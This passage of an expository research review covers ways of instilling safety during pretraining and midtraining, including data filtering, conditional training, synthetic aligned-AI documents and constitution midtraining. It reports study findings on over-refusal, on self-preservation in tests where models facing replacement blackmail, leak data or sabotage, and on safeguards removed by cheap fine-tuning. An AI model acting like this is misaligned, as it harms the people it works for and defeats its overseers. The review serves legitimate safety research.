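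Filtering was selective, and it mattered more in larger models. On mutations, the researchers measured how well a model's ranking agreed with laboratory results, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. These are the gains from growing the model from 8 million to 3 billion parameters:

| Proteins | Unfiltered model | Model trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
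| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filtered model thus got almost the full benefit of scale on non-viral proteins but only about a third of it on viral ones. The filter did most of its damage on retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best. It had almost no effect on mutation scores for some other families, so a model with a low average score can still have abilities that the filter did not remove.

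Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins brought even the largest model back to the unfiltered model's level for only $47 to $79 of computing. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. They conclude that filtering can suppress an ability but isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. The data company Scale and its academic partners had also found that harmful knowledge can survive filtering in biological models and that common techniques can recover it.

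### Whether filtering lasts longer in language models

*Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as unusually durable, while the protein study presents it as cheap to undo. Much of this disagreement comes from their different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with post-training safeguards, which are far weaker. Maiwald and colleagues consider the cost to an attacker, and estimate that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning runs would cost only about $50.

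The amounts of computing are also similar. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each of O'Brien's runs took about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and restoring the largest protein model took between $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ and $2.4 \times 10^{19}$. The tokens used were roughly 0.3% to 0.4% of the pretraining total for the protein model and 0.06% for O'Brien's. By this measure, the protein filter lasted at least as long.

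The comparison is rough because the papers differ on what O'Brien's runs achieved. O'Brien and colleagues describe models that resisted up to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, while Maiwald and colleagues describe that number of tokens as the most needed to recover the lost performance. The tests also differ, since a protein model counted as restored when it matched an unfiltered model at predicting sequences or mutations, whereas the language models had to answer questions about biology.

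There are still reasons to expect language models to differ from protein models. Almost all the relevant protein data is public and catalogued, so the protein study didn't account for the work of finding it. The dangerous parts of a text corpus are scattered through web pages and papers, and somebody without a prepared collection would have to find and sort them. For language models, the scarcity of good data may be a bigger obstacle than the price of computing. Protein models also seem to recover some of the lost ability from permitted data. Further training on mutations in non-viral proteins improved the filtered model on viral ones, while O'Brien's models gained nothing from unrelated Wikipedia articles. The comparison is uneven, though, because those articles are much further from the target than non-viral proteins are.

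It is unclear how model size affects recovery from filtering. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to regain the capability they had lost to filtering. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share, partly because they had lost more of it to begin with. Each protein model was trained only once, and neither study tested models larger than 3 billion parameters. The results therefore don't establish what would happen in the largest models, where a safeguard against misuse matters most.

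### Knowledge from outside the model, and lost uses

Filtering limits what a model learns in pretraining, but the model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with Claude's help and gave the models each question along with a paper's abstract containing the answer. The filtered models performed well. Adding circuit breaking prevented much of this, but none of the defences held when the test also included fine-tuning.

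Filtering pretraining data doesn't stop a model from finding dangerous information online, and this weakness is growing now that models often search the web themselves. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could find the same information by searching without the model. That is a good answer for isolated facts, but a capable model might also explain and combine what it finds. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering still helps in that case, because a model that hasn't learned a subject in training has to work through it in its written reasoning, where a monitor has a better chance of noticing.

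This limitation can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could remove dual-use knowledge from the model, keep the documents in a separate database and give only approved users access to it. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the removed text, which they expect to cost much less than starting again. Both arrangements, like GRAM, would let vaccine researchers keep using abilities that filtering would otherwise remove, but somebody must decide which users to trust.

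Filtering also suits only some kinds of danger. O'Brien and colleagues expect it to work for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity.

### What developers report doing

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. Meta reports it for Llama 3, for example, and Google for Gemma 3. However, O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these filters resemble the ones in the experiments.

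Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leave out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, trained its open version without a large set of viral proteins and found that this made it much worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Modular pretraining is still experimental, and Anthropic had not used it in any production model when the work appeared in July 2026.

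## Shaping values during pretraining

Cruelty and dishonesty appear throughout the pretraining text, so filtering is a poor way to deal with them. Researchers who want to use pretraining to shape a model's behavior have therefore mostly added text instead of only removing it. They have labelled good and bad passages, rewritten harmful pages, written documents about well-behaved AI systems, and inserted comments in the voice of the future assistant.

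### Conditional training

One early method attaches a judgement to every sentence. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, split each document into segments, usually single sentences, and had an automatic scorer give each segment $x^i$ a reward. They put a tag $c^i$ before the segment, marking it good if the reward reached a chosen threshold and bad if it didn't. The model then learned to predict both tags and text:

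$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \Big[\log p_\theta\big(c^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}\big) + \log p_\theta\big(x^i \mid c^{\leq i}, x^{<i}\big)\Big]$$

Here $c^{<i}$ and $x^{<i}$ are the earlier tags and segments. This method is called conditional training. When the model is in use, the developer starts its output with the good tag, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that tag in training.

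Suppose 5% of the sentences in the pretraining text are offensive, and the scorer tags 90% of them as bad and every harmless sentence as good. A model trained without the tags would write offensive sentences about 5% of the time. Among the sentences tagged good, 0.5 in 95.5 are offensive, so a model trained with the tags and prompted with the good one would write offensive sentences about 0.5% of the time. The scorer's errors limit how low this rate can go. Unlike filtering, tagging lets the model learn vocabulary and facts from the sentences marked bad.

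Korbak's team tested this on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. They had three goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following the Python style guide. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the five methods they tried, it gave the best overall balance, and it roughly matched ordinary pretraining on language tests, though not on writing working programs. Filtering also reduced bad output, but it reduced capability more on two of the three goals.

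A classifier trained on labelled comments scored the text for toxicity, and software checked it for personal information and style errors. People judged none of it directly, despite the paper's title. The same scorers also graded the finished models, which could make the improvement look larger than it would to a person.

To test whether the tags were needed from the start, the researchers pretrained models in the ordinary way on 50% or 90% of the text and switched to conditional training for the rest. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the model with tags throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the model with tags in the last half and 0.0023 for the one with tags in the last tenth. The difference grew when InstructGPT wrote prompts to draw out personal information and improved them over ten rounds. The model with tags throughout took all ten rounds to reach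 the score that a fine-tuned model had after one. Its score was still rising at the end, so a persistent attacker would have got further.

Korbak and colleagues concluded that developers should include human preferences from the beginning of pretraining. But the model trained with tags throughout also saw ten times as many tagged tokens as the model that got them only in the last tenth of training. Either the earlier start or the additional tagged tokens would explain its advantage, and several later experiments have the same problem.

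### Rewriting and tagging harmful pages

A tag marks a passage as bad but doesn't explain why. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the reasons. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and treated them according to their score. A small Llama model rewrote pages scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining what was wrong or dangerous. For example, it turned a page displaying a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why people did it.

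Pages scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. The model then turned these dialogues into essays on the ethics of the behaviour, written like ordinary educational web pages. The researchers also inserted a special marker at 5% of the token positions in harmful passages and never used it in safe ones.

A procedure called SafeBeam uses the harm marker to steer the finished model. At each step, it keeps several possible continuations and computes the probability that the marker would come next after each one. It discards the half with the highest probabilities of the marker and picks the most likely continuation from the rest.

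The models had 1.7 billion parameters, and all of them received the same fine-tuning, which included refusals. Immediately afterwards, almost none complied with harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned them on school mathematics and tested them again:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
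| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with essays on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, with the harm marker | about 8% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model slightly worse than no intervention did. Maini and colleagues think that a model never trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is consistent with the experiments on weapons knowledge, because a model that can't explain a technique it never learned can still agree to a request it doesn't recognise as harmful.

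The marker also worked much better when it was introduced during pretraining. When the researchers introduced it only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training. Here too, the pretraining version used far more examples, so the result supports including large amounts of safety text in pretraining but doesn't show that the timing itself made the difference.

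A model can also resist harmful requests by refusing too much. Maini's team found no sign of over-refusal on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful. Minder and colleagues later tested the same model, SafeLM, on other prompts, and it refused 33.2% of the harmless ones, about twice the rate of their own small models. Fine-tuning SafeLM's base model on their data lowered the refusal rate to 17.3%, but attacks then succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's robustness therefore probably comes from its tendency to refuse requests in general.

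### Why some toxic text can help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer a more exact account of why filtering can backfire. Many concepts correspond to directions in a network's internal activity, and a developer can weaken a behaviour by pushing the activity away from its direction. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

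$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If toxicity and an unrelated concept have an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the other concept, compared with 0.2 units at an entanglement of 0.2. In a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, rare features were the most entangled, and adding more examples of them sharply reduced the overlap. If toxicity is rare in the pretraining text, a developer may be unable to suppress it without damaging something else.

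To test this on language models, the team trained versions of Olmo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. More of them made the internal representation of toxicity clearer, and simple classifiers reading the network's activity became slightly better at spotting toxic text. The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. These are average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for responses to prompts about minority groups and other people who are often targets of abuse:

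| Method | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the clean model but was less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering made it much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the score of 2.6 overstates the practical benefit. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with weak steering and the clean model with medium steering. The 4chan model had lower toxicity (16.3 against 28.3) and lower loss (2.65 against 2.72).

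When the share of toxic text rose above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment. Supervised fine-tuning, the most commonly used of the three treatments, benefited by less than two points. The study doesn't measure the risk from people who download the 4chan model. Steering happens while the model runs, so they can leave it out, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had used clean text.

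### Stories that models learn about AI

Pretraining text also contains a lot about AI, from *The Terminator* to research papers on deceptive models. A base model asked to continue a conversation with an AI assistant may draw on this material to predict what the assistant would do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, use the term alignment prior for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model produces in this role. If most of the AI systems in the text behave badly, the prior could lean towards misaligned behaviour, and writing that warns about misaligned AI could contribute to the problem.

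Researchers at Geodesic and elsewhere pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI. The blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including any that mentioned a term such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI" and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. AI systems behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

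The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles and textbooks on AI safety. Each question gave the model a situation and two possible actions. In one question, for example, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own goals. The misaligned action always offered the model some advantage, such as more power or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They included news stories, research papers and fiction. The 1,503 textbook questions had no documents of their own.

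After pretraining and midtraining, all four models went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on nearly the same data as Olmo 3. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action:

| Pretraining text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | The same, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
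|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones. Doing both brought the base model's rate down to 4%, but after post-training, removing bad examples made no consistent difference. This is convenient for developers, because writing new documents is easier than finding and removing every unflattering mention of AI in trillions of tokens.

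The model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, which is less alarming given that guessing would produce a rate of 50%. The drop to 31% after filtering is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models more likely to choose misaligned actions. Deliberately adding misaligned documents raised the rate by only six points and made no difference on the textbook questions.

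The model trained on misaligned documents was the worst of the four base models, yet after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, 27% of the time against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that Li's explanation may apply, and that a model familiar with bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. If so, the exposure must be long, because when they added a tenth as many misaligned documents near the end of training, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time. The improvement also began before post-training. The model's rate fell sharply early in midtraining, even though the new text contained the same share of misaligned documents as before. The team has no clear explanation, and it trained each version only once, so chance may have played a part.

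### How far the effect reaches

The documents may have worked partly because they were so similar to the test. The good results on textbook questions show that the model hadn't just memorised answers, but those questions cover the same kinds of danger as the documents. Classic novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, were less closely related to the test and did much worse than the targeted documents. This may be because most of their words describe scenery and plot, or because a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't generalise from a story about a friendly companion to a decision about its own shutdown.

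Ordinary training can reach similar scores. The released Olmo 3 7B, which was not trained on such documents, chose the misaligned action on 15% of the article questions without a system prompt, close to the 13% of Tice's best unfiltered model. Olmo had trained on about ten times as much text and was much more capable, so the documents might help less in a model with better training overall.

Tice's team tested how well the effect lasted by fine-tuning the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models kept roughly the alignment they had after post-training, with no sign of the return to pretraining behaviour that Ji's theory of elasticity predicts. But all four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful data, whether bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and no pretraining text consistently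 protected them. One of the models trained on aligned documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

The documents also lowered average accuracy across seven capability tests, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The model trained on aligned documents throughout lost the most, dropping from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning. Tice and colleagues call the loss minimal and suspect that some of it is random variation. Still, a company competing on benchmarks would find a four-point loss hard to accept, unless better documents could avoid it.

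### Comments in the assistant's own voice

Tice's documents describe AI systems from the outside, whereas Synthetic Persona Pretraining (Minder and colleagues, August 2026) trains the model to act as the assistant during pretraining. Its aim, based on the persona selection model, is to put the right character into the pretraining text so that post-training can select it.

The team wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm, personal dignity and the use of power. A language model then wrote first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents, applying the constitution to each document's subject. The selected documents included everything a classifier had rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. Each reflection averaged 53 tokens and appeared at a random point in its document, after a marker that would later open the assistant's turns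 in conversation. The model being trained could not use the reflection when predicting the rest of the document, so it learned the original text as usual. The reflections made up only 0.55% of the training tokens.

The main experiment trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. Some models had reflections in their data throughout pretraining, some only in a final stage, some in both, and some not at all. Every model then received supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with responses generated by the same language model using the same constitution.

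The team tested values with moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. In one, an AI finds that somebody has fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report it or hide it to keep the drug available. Models trained with reflections from the start chose the risky option, in this case deception, 18 percentage points less often than models with ordinary pretraining and 19 points less often than models that got the reflections only at the end. They also scored 14 points higher than the late group on the hardest third of a test of the constitution itself. When the researchers ranked the values behind each model's choices, truthfulness and justice came first for the models that got reflections from the start, while learning and creativity came first for all the others.

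These are still choices between prepared options. The models were so small that they often hedged or refused when writing freely, so the team compared the probabilities they gave to each option. The researchers also checked the dataset's labels for which actions in the dilemmas were risky. They judged only 42.8% of the labels correct and used only those in their results. Putting the doubtful labels back didn't change the ranking of the models.

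### Why post-training has to match

The effect of the values taught in pretraining depended heavily on post-training. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on the same prompts but used the original responses from public datasets, the advantage on the moral dilemmas largely disappeared. Post-training has to attach the assistant to the character from pretraining, which they call persona binding. Using the same marker in both stages wasn't enough to do this, because the assistant in the fine-tuning conversations also has to sound like that character.

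Another experiment shows that the assistant can use material it saw only in pretraining. The researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution and checked whether the finished model would still cite it. The model with early reflections did so at 21% of its normal rate on average. The ordinary model never did, but it had no way to, since it had never seen the article.

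A developer that controls both stages can plan for them to match. A company that fine-tunes another developer's base model may not have the constitution or know what the reflections sounded like. It could lose most of the benefit without noticing, because the model would still answer questions normally.

### Values that outlast refusals

Refusals were easier to break than values. Minder's team removed the direction in the network's activity that is associated with refusing. In a separate test, they changed the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Either change made every model vulnerable to harmful requests, and the models with reflections lost the most resistance. But the models with reflections from the start still made the best choices in the dilemmas and on the test of the constitution. A model can evidently lose its tendency to refuse while keeping much of its ability to identify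 the better action, though that ability is little protection against a user who wants instructions for a crime.

Further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry education had a similar effect, raising the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Early reflections did not clearly protect against this. Every model's scores on values also fell, though the models with an early start still scored higher than the others.

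The team then repeated the chemistry training with 3,000 safety examples mixed in, equal to 5% of the chemistry data. Harmful requests again succeeded only about 2% of the time, and the scores on values also recovered. This worked for every model, including those without reflections, so the fix doesn't depend on what happened in pretraining.

Trials with 1.7-billion-parameter models suggest that the form of the reflections matters. Third-person comments and plain summaries barely improved results on the constitution test, and reflections on only harmful or only harmless documents worked less well than reflections on both. Increasing the share of safety examples in post-training, up to 60% of the data, made the models better at resisting attacks but hardly changed their values.

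### Three answers about timing

Maini's colleagues Sam, Goyal and others (2026) tested when to begin in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using the same rewritten pages, refusals and harm marker. They introduced this material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on safe text.

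With ordinary decoding, which samples from the ten most likely tokens at each step, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models both before and after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best in all three cases, probably because the procedure depends on a strong link between the marker and harmful text. But against attacks that searched automatically for disruptive text, SafeBeam worked better in the models with a start at 20% or 60%. Safety reduced capability only slightly, and the model with the earliest start had the highest average score, 37.2%, compared with 35.6% to 36.7% for the others.

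Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. They offer this as a hypothesis. Their answer on timing differs from those of the other two teams:

| | Tice and colleagues | Sam and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest models | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
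| Added text | documents about AI behaving well | rewritten pages, refusals, ethics essays, harm marker | first-person reflections |
| Timings compared | throughout, midtraining only, or just after midtraining | from 0%, 20% or 60%, or never | throughout, final stage only, or both |
| Amount of added text | ten times more when added throughout | more with an earlier start | the same for early and late |
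| Behaviour tested | choices between two actions | compliance with harmful requests | choices in dilemmas, following a constitution, resisting attacks |
| Best timing | late is nearly as good as throughout | often 20% to 60% with ordinary decoding, 0% with SafeBeam | early for values, late is enough for resisting attacks |

The two teams disagree partly because they tested different things. Sam's tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, which is close to what Minder's team counts as resisting attacks. For that behaviour, both teams found that a model doesn't need safety text from the first token. This makes sense if refusing is a fairly shallow habit that depends on recent examples. Minder's team bases its case for an early start on moral choices, which Sam's team didn't test.

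Tice's team did test choices, and its conclusion looks like the opposite of Minder's. The full numbers bring them closer together. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the article questions, without a system prompt after post-training:

| When the aligned documents were added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
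| In a further 1 billion tokens after midtraining | 1% | 15% |

The later the documents came, the better the base model scored, but the more of the gain post-training undid. The model with documents throughout lost four points, and the two that got them late lost 14 and 18. This fits Minder's finding that values learned early are harder to change. The two late models used the same 500 million tokens of synthetic text and still ended up nine points apart, so the two-point difference between the better of them and the model with documents throughout means little.

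The design of the added text may also matter. Tice's documents describe the test situations almost directly, and a model can learn that sort of lesson quickly late in training. Minder's reflections comment on ordinary web pages and never mention the dilemmas, so a model has to infer a general character from millions of small examples, which could well take longer. Tice's late versions also did nearly as well with a tenth of the documents, which suggests that late text is more effective per token. Minder's early and late versions used the same reflections, so they give the cleanest comparison of timing.

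Scale explains some of the remaining disagreement. At 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Minder's early models beat the late ones by only about four points on the dilemmas, compared with 19 in the larger experiment. The smaller experiment alone would have given little reason to start early. But Tice's models were larger still and showed no such advantage, so size can't be the main reason for the disagreement. The trend in Minder's results also rests on only two data points, because the team tested two sizes and trained each model once. Parameters and tokens increased together, so their effects can't be separated.

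None of the three teams used reinforcement learning in post-training. Tice's results suggest that even supervised fine-tuning and preference training can undo much of what a model learns late, and a long reinforcement learning run that rewards finished tasks might undo more. If values learned early do last longer, the difference should be easiest to see after such a run.

Starting early also makes mistakes much harder to correct. Each of Tice's full training runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $35,000, for a model far smaller than commercial ones. Adding documents after midtraining only required training an existing model on a billion more tokens.

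## Training on documents about values between pretraining and post-training

Between March and June 2026, three leading laboratories published trials of alignment midtraining, in which a base model trains on documents about good conduct before post-training. Other researchers have since run more demanding tests of the method. Some trials found large improvements and others found almost none.

### What example conversations leave open

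Post-training examples cover only a small part of the situations a model will encounter in use. A developer can train on a hundred thousand chats and still have no example of a model that finds a secret while managing a company's email.

The examples also don't establish the motive. A refusal to help with a fraud is as consistent with reward-seeking as with concern for the victims.

More examples of the same kind don't settle the matter. Let $A$ and $B$ be two motives and $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ the training examples. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the motives after training are

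$$\frac{P(A \mid d_1, \ldots, d_n)}{P(B \mid d_1, \ldots, d_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid A)}{P(d_i \mid B)}$$

The first fraction on the right gives the odds before fine-tuning. Each further factor measures how much better $A$ explains one example than $B$ does, and it equals 1 when both explain it equally well. If the base model favours $B$ by four to one, ten thousand ambiguous examples leave those odds unchanged. Alignment midtraining is meant to change the odds before fine-tuning begins.

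A neural network doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the rule also suggests a weakness: a few fine-tuning examples could reverse the effect of midtraining. Suppose midtraining raises the odds of $A$ over $B$ to 1,000 to 1, and fine-tuning then includes four examples that are each ten times more likely under $B$. The odds become 10 to 1 in favour of $B$.

### From a written spec to a trained model

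The developer first writes a spec or constitution. A language model then writes thousands of documents that discuss it, and the developer trains a base model on these. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes. According to *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), the documents teach the model the content of the spec and the reasons for it, and the conversations teach the model to act on them.

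Most of the effort goes into making the documents varied. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's process. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then splits these into several thousand subtypes and writes several documents of each, and a fresh copy of Claude reviews and rewrites every one. Under the instructions, the documents should vary in tone, with some criticizing the constitution, and must not invent facts about the world.

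The same content could go into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers. Kutasov and colleagues converted their documents into such conversations and trained separate models on each version. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it, but the difference was small on open-ended questions. The team argues that a model has learned from pretraining to absorb facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant tends to make things up.

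### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a deliberately trivial example. They wrote two specs for an AI with the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec attributed these tastes to a belief that things should be affordable, and the other to a fondness for American culture. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

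The cheese conversations fitted both explanations, but each model generalised according to its own spec. The first model favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the conversations showed the same leanings more weakly.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to separate two possible effects. Documents about affordability might simply make a model like cheap things, whatever training follows, or they might change what it learns from the cheese conversations. Only the second effect would show that midtraining controls how a model generalises. If $T$ is the model's score for a trait, $M$ stands for the documents and $F$ for the cheese conversations,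 the contribution of the combination is

$$T(+M, +F) - T(-M, +F) - T(+M, -F) + T(-M, -F)$$

Suppose a model scores 30% with neither the documents nor the conversations, 35% with only the conversations, 40% with only the documents and 60% with both. If the separate gains of 5 and 10 points added up, the model would score 45%, so the combination contributes another 15 points.

Two values and six models gave twelve such contributions. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the model in the original experiment, the contribution was 16 points for the American values and −4 for affordability, which is within the margin of error. Baines's team trained each model once and lacked some of the original data and scoring code. Even so, the effect looks real but unreliable, and nobody could have predicted which models would show it.

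### The agentic misalignment test

Agentic misalignment is a test in which a model manages a company's email. The emails show that the company may replace the model, which can prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. In the blackmail version, the emails also show that the employee in charge of shutting the model down is having an affair.

Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation for this experiment. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and it borrows from Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning conversation consisted of one question and one answer, with no email or tools. The team started from released Qwen models, which had already gone through post-training, so training on the documents came between an old round of post-training and a new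 one.

The table gives the share of cases in which the model did something harmful. Baines and colleagues later retested the same released models, and their figures follow the original ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original and retest | Qwen3-32B, original and retest |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary instruction training | 68%, 67% | 54%, 51% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48%, 48% | 14%, 14% |
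| Documents, then conversations | 5%, 3% | 7%, 11% |

For Qwen2.5, the documents accounted for most of the reduction in the rate. For Qwen3, the conversations alone produced nearly all of it, and in the retest the documents lowered the rate by only another three percentage points. The test also overlaps with the training. Its setting, an email agent facing replacement, is new, but the spec discussed at length how a model should think about being replaced.

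Training on the documents first also reduced the number of conversations needed. Li's team kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a given rate of misalignment. Qwen3 needed 60 times fewer if the conversations contained no written reasoning and 10 times fewer if they did. These figures don't include the work of producing the documents. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did as well without the documents, and misalignment approached zero in both versions. Li and colleagues accept that midtraining may add little for a developer who does a lot of reasoning training, though a harder test might still show a difference.

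The team also compared three specs built on the same five rules: one with the rules alone, one that explained the values behind them, and one that added detailed subrules. Both additions improved behaviour. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules, and 2% with explanations.

### How long the effect lasts

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) continued training two of Li's released Qwen3 models on harmless, unrelated conversations. Only one of the models had received the documents before its alignment conversations. Both drifted back towards their old behaviour. At their worst points, the model without the documents had lost 88% of its improvement, and the model with them had lost 39%. The experiment used a single run for each model, but it is direct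 evidence that the documents made the new behaviour harder to erase.

The same researchers found that the training had made the models worse at GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Li's team had not measured this effect. It probably arose because Claude had written the alignment conversations, and imitating another model's reasoning damaged Qwen's own. Mixing in unrelated answers that Qwen had written restored most of the accuracy and kept the new behaviour. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts didn't help. When the team added Qwen's answers only after the alignment training, accuracy recovered but the good behaviour faded.

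A smaller experiment found a much less durable effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The documents also contained about 5.1 million tokens of relevant text and the answers only about 0.2 million, so the initial gap is weak evidence about which format is better.

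### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in the agentic misalignment test. Kutasov and colleagues came to favour the explanation that the models had little guidance on how to behave as agents, because nearly all of their safety data consisted of chats without tools. On this account, the models fell back on their pretraining prior, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what an AI in such a story would be expected to do. The team also considered whether training had rewarded such behaviour by accident, or whether it was a side effect of training for capability.

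To test this, the team changed the AI's name in a scenario that offers a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under other, randomly chosen names than it did as Claude. Safety training had evidently tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, so the training had less effect under a different name. But the rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so the name explains only some of the misconduct. The test also doesn't identify which pretraining text was responsible, though Kutasov and colleagues suspect science fiction.

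The team then tried to change the prior itself by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, followed by ordinary conversations. None of the stories was written with blackmail or similar temptations in mind, yet misalignment on these tests fell significantly. A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. The team doesn't know which features of the stories matter, and acknowledges that any fiction about kind and ethical AI might work.

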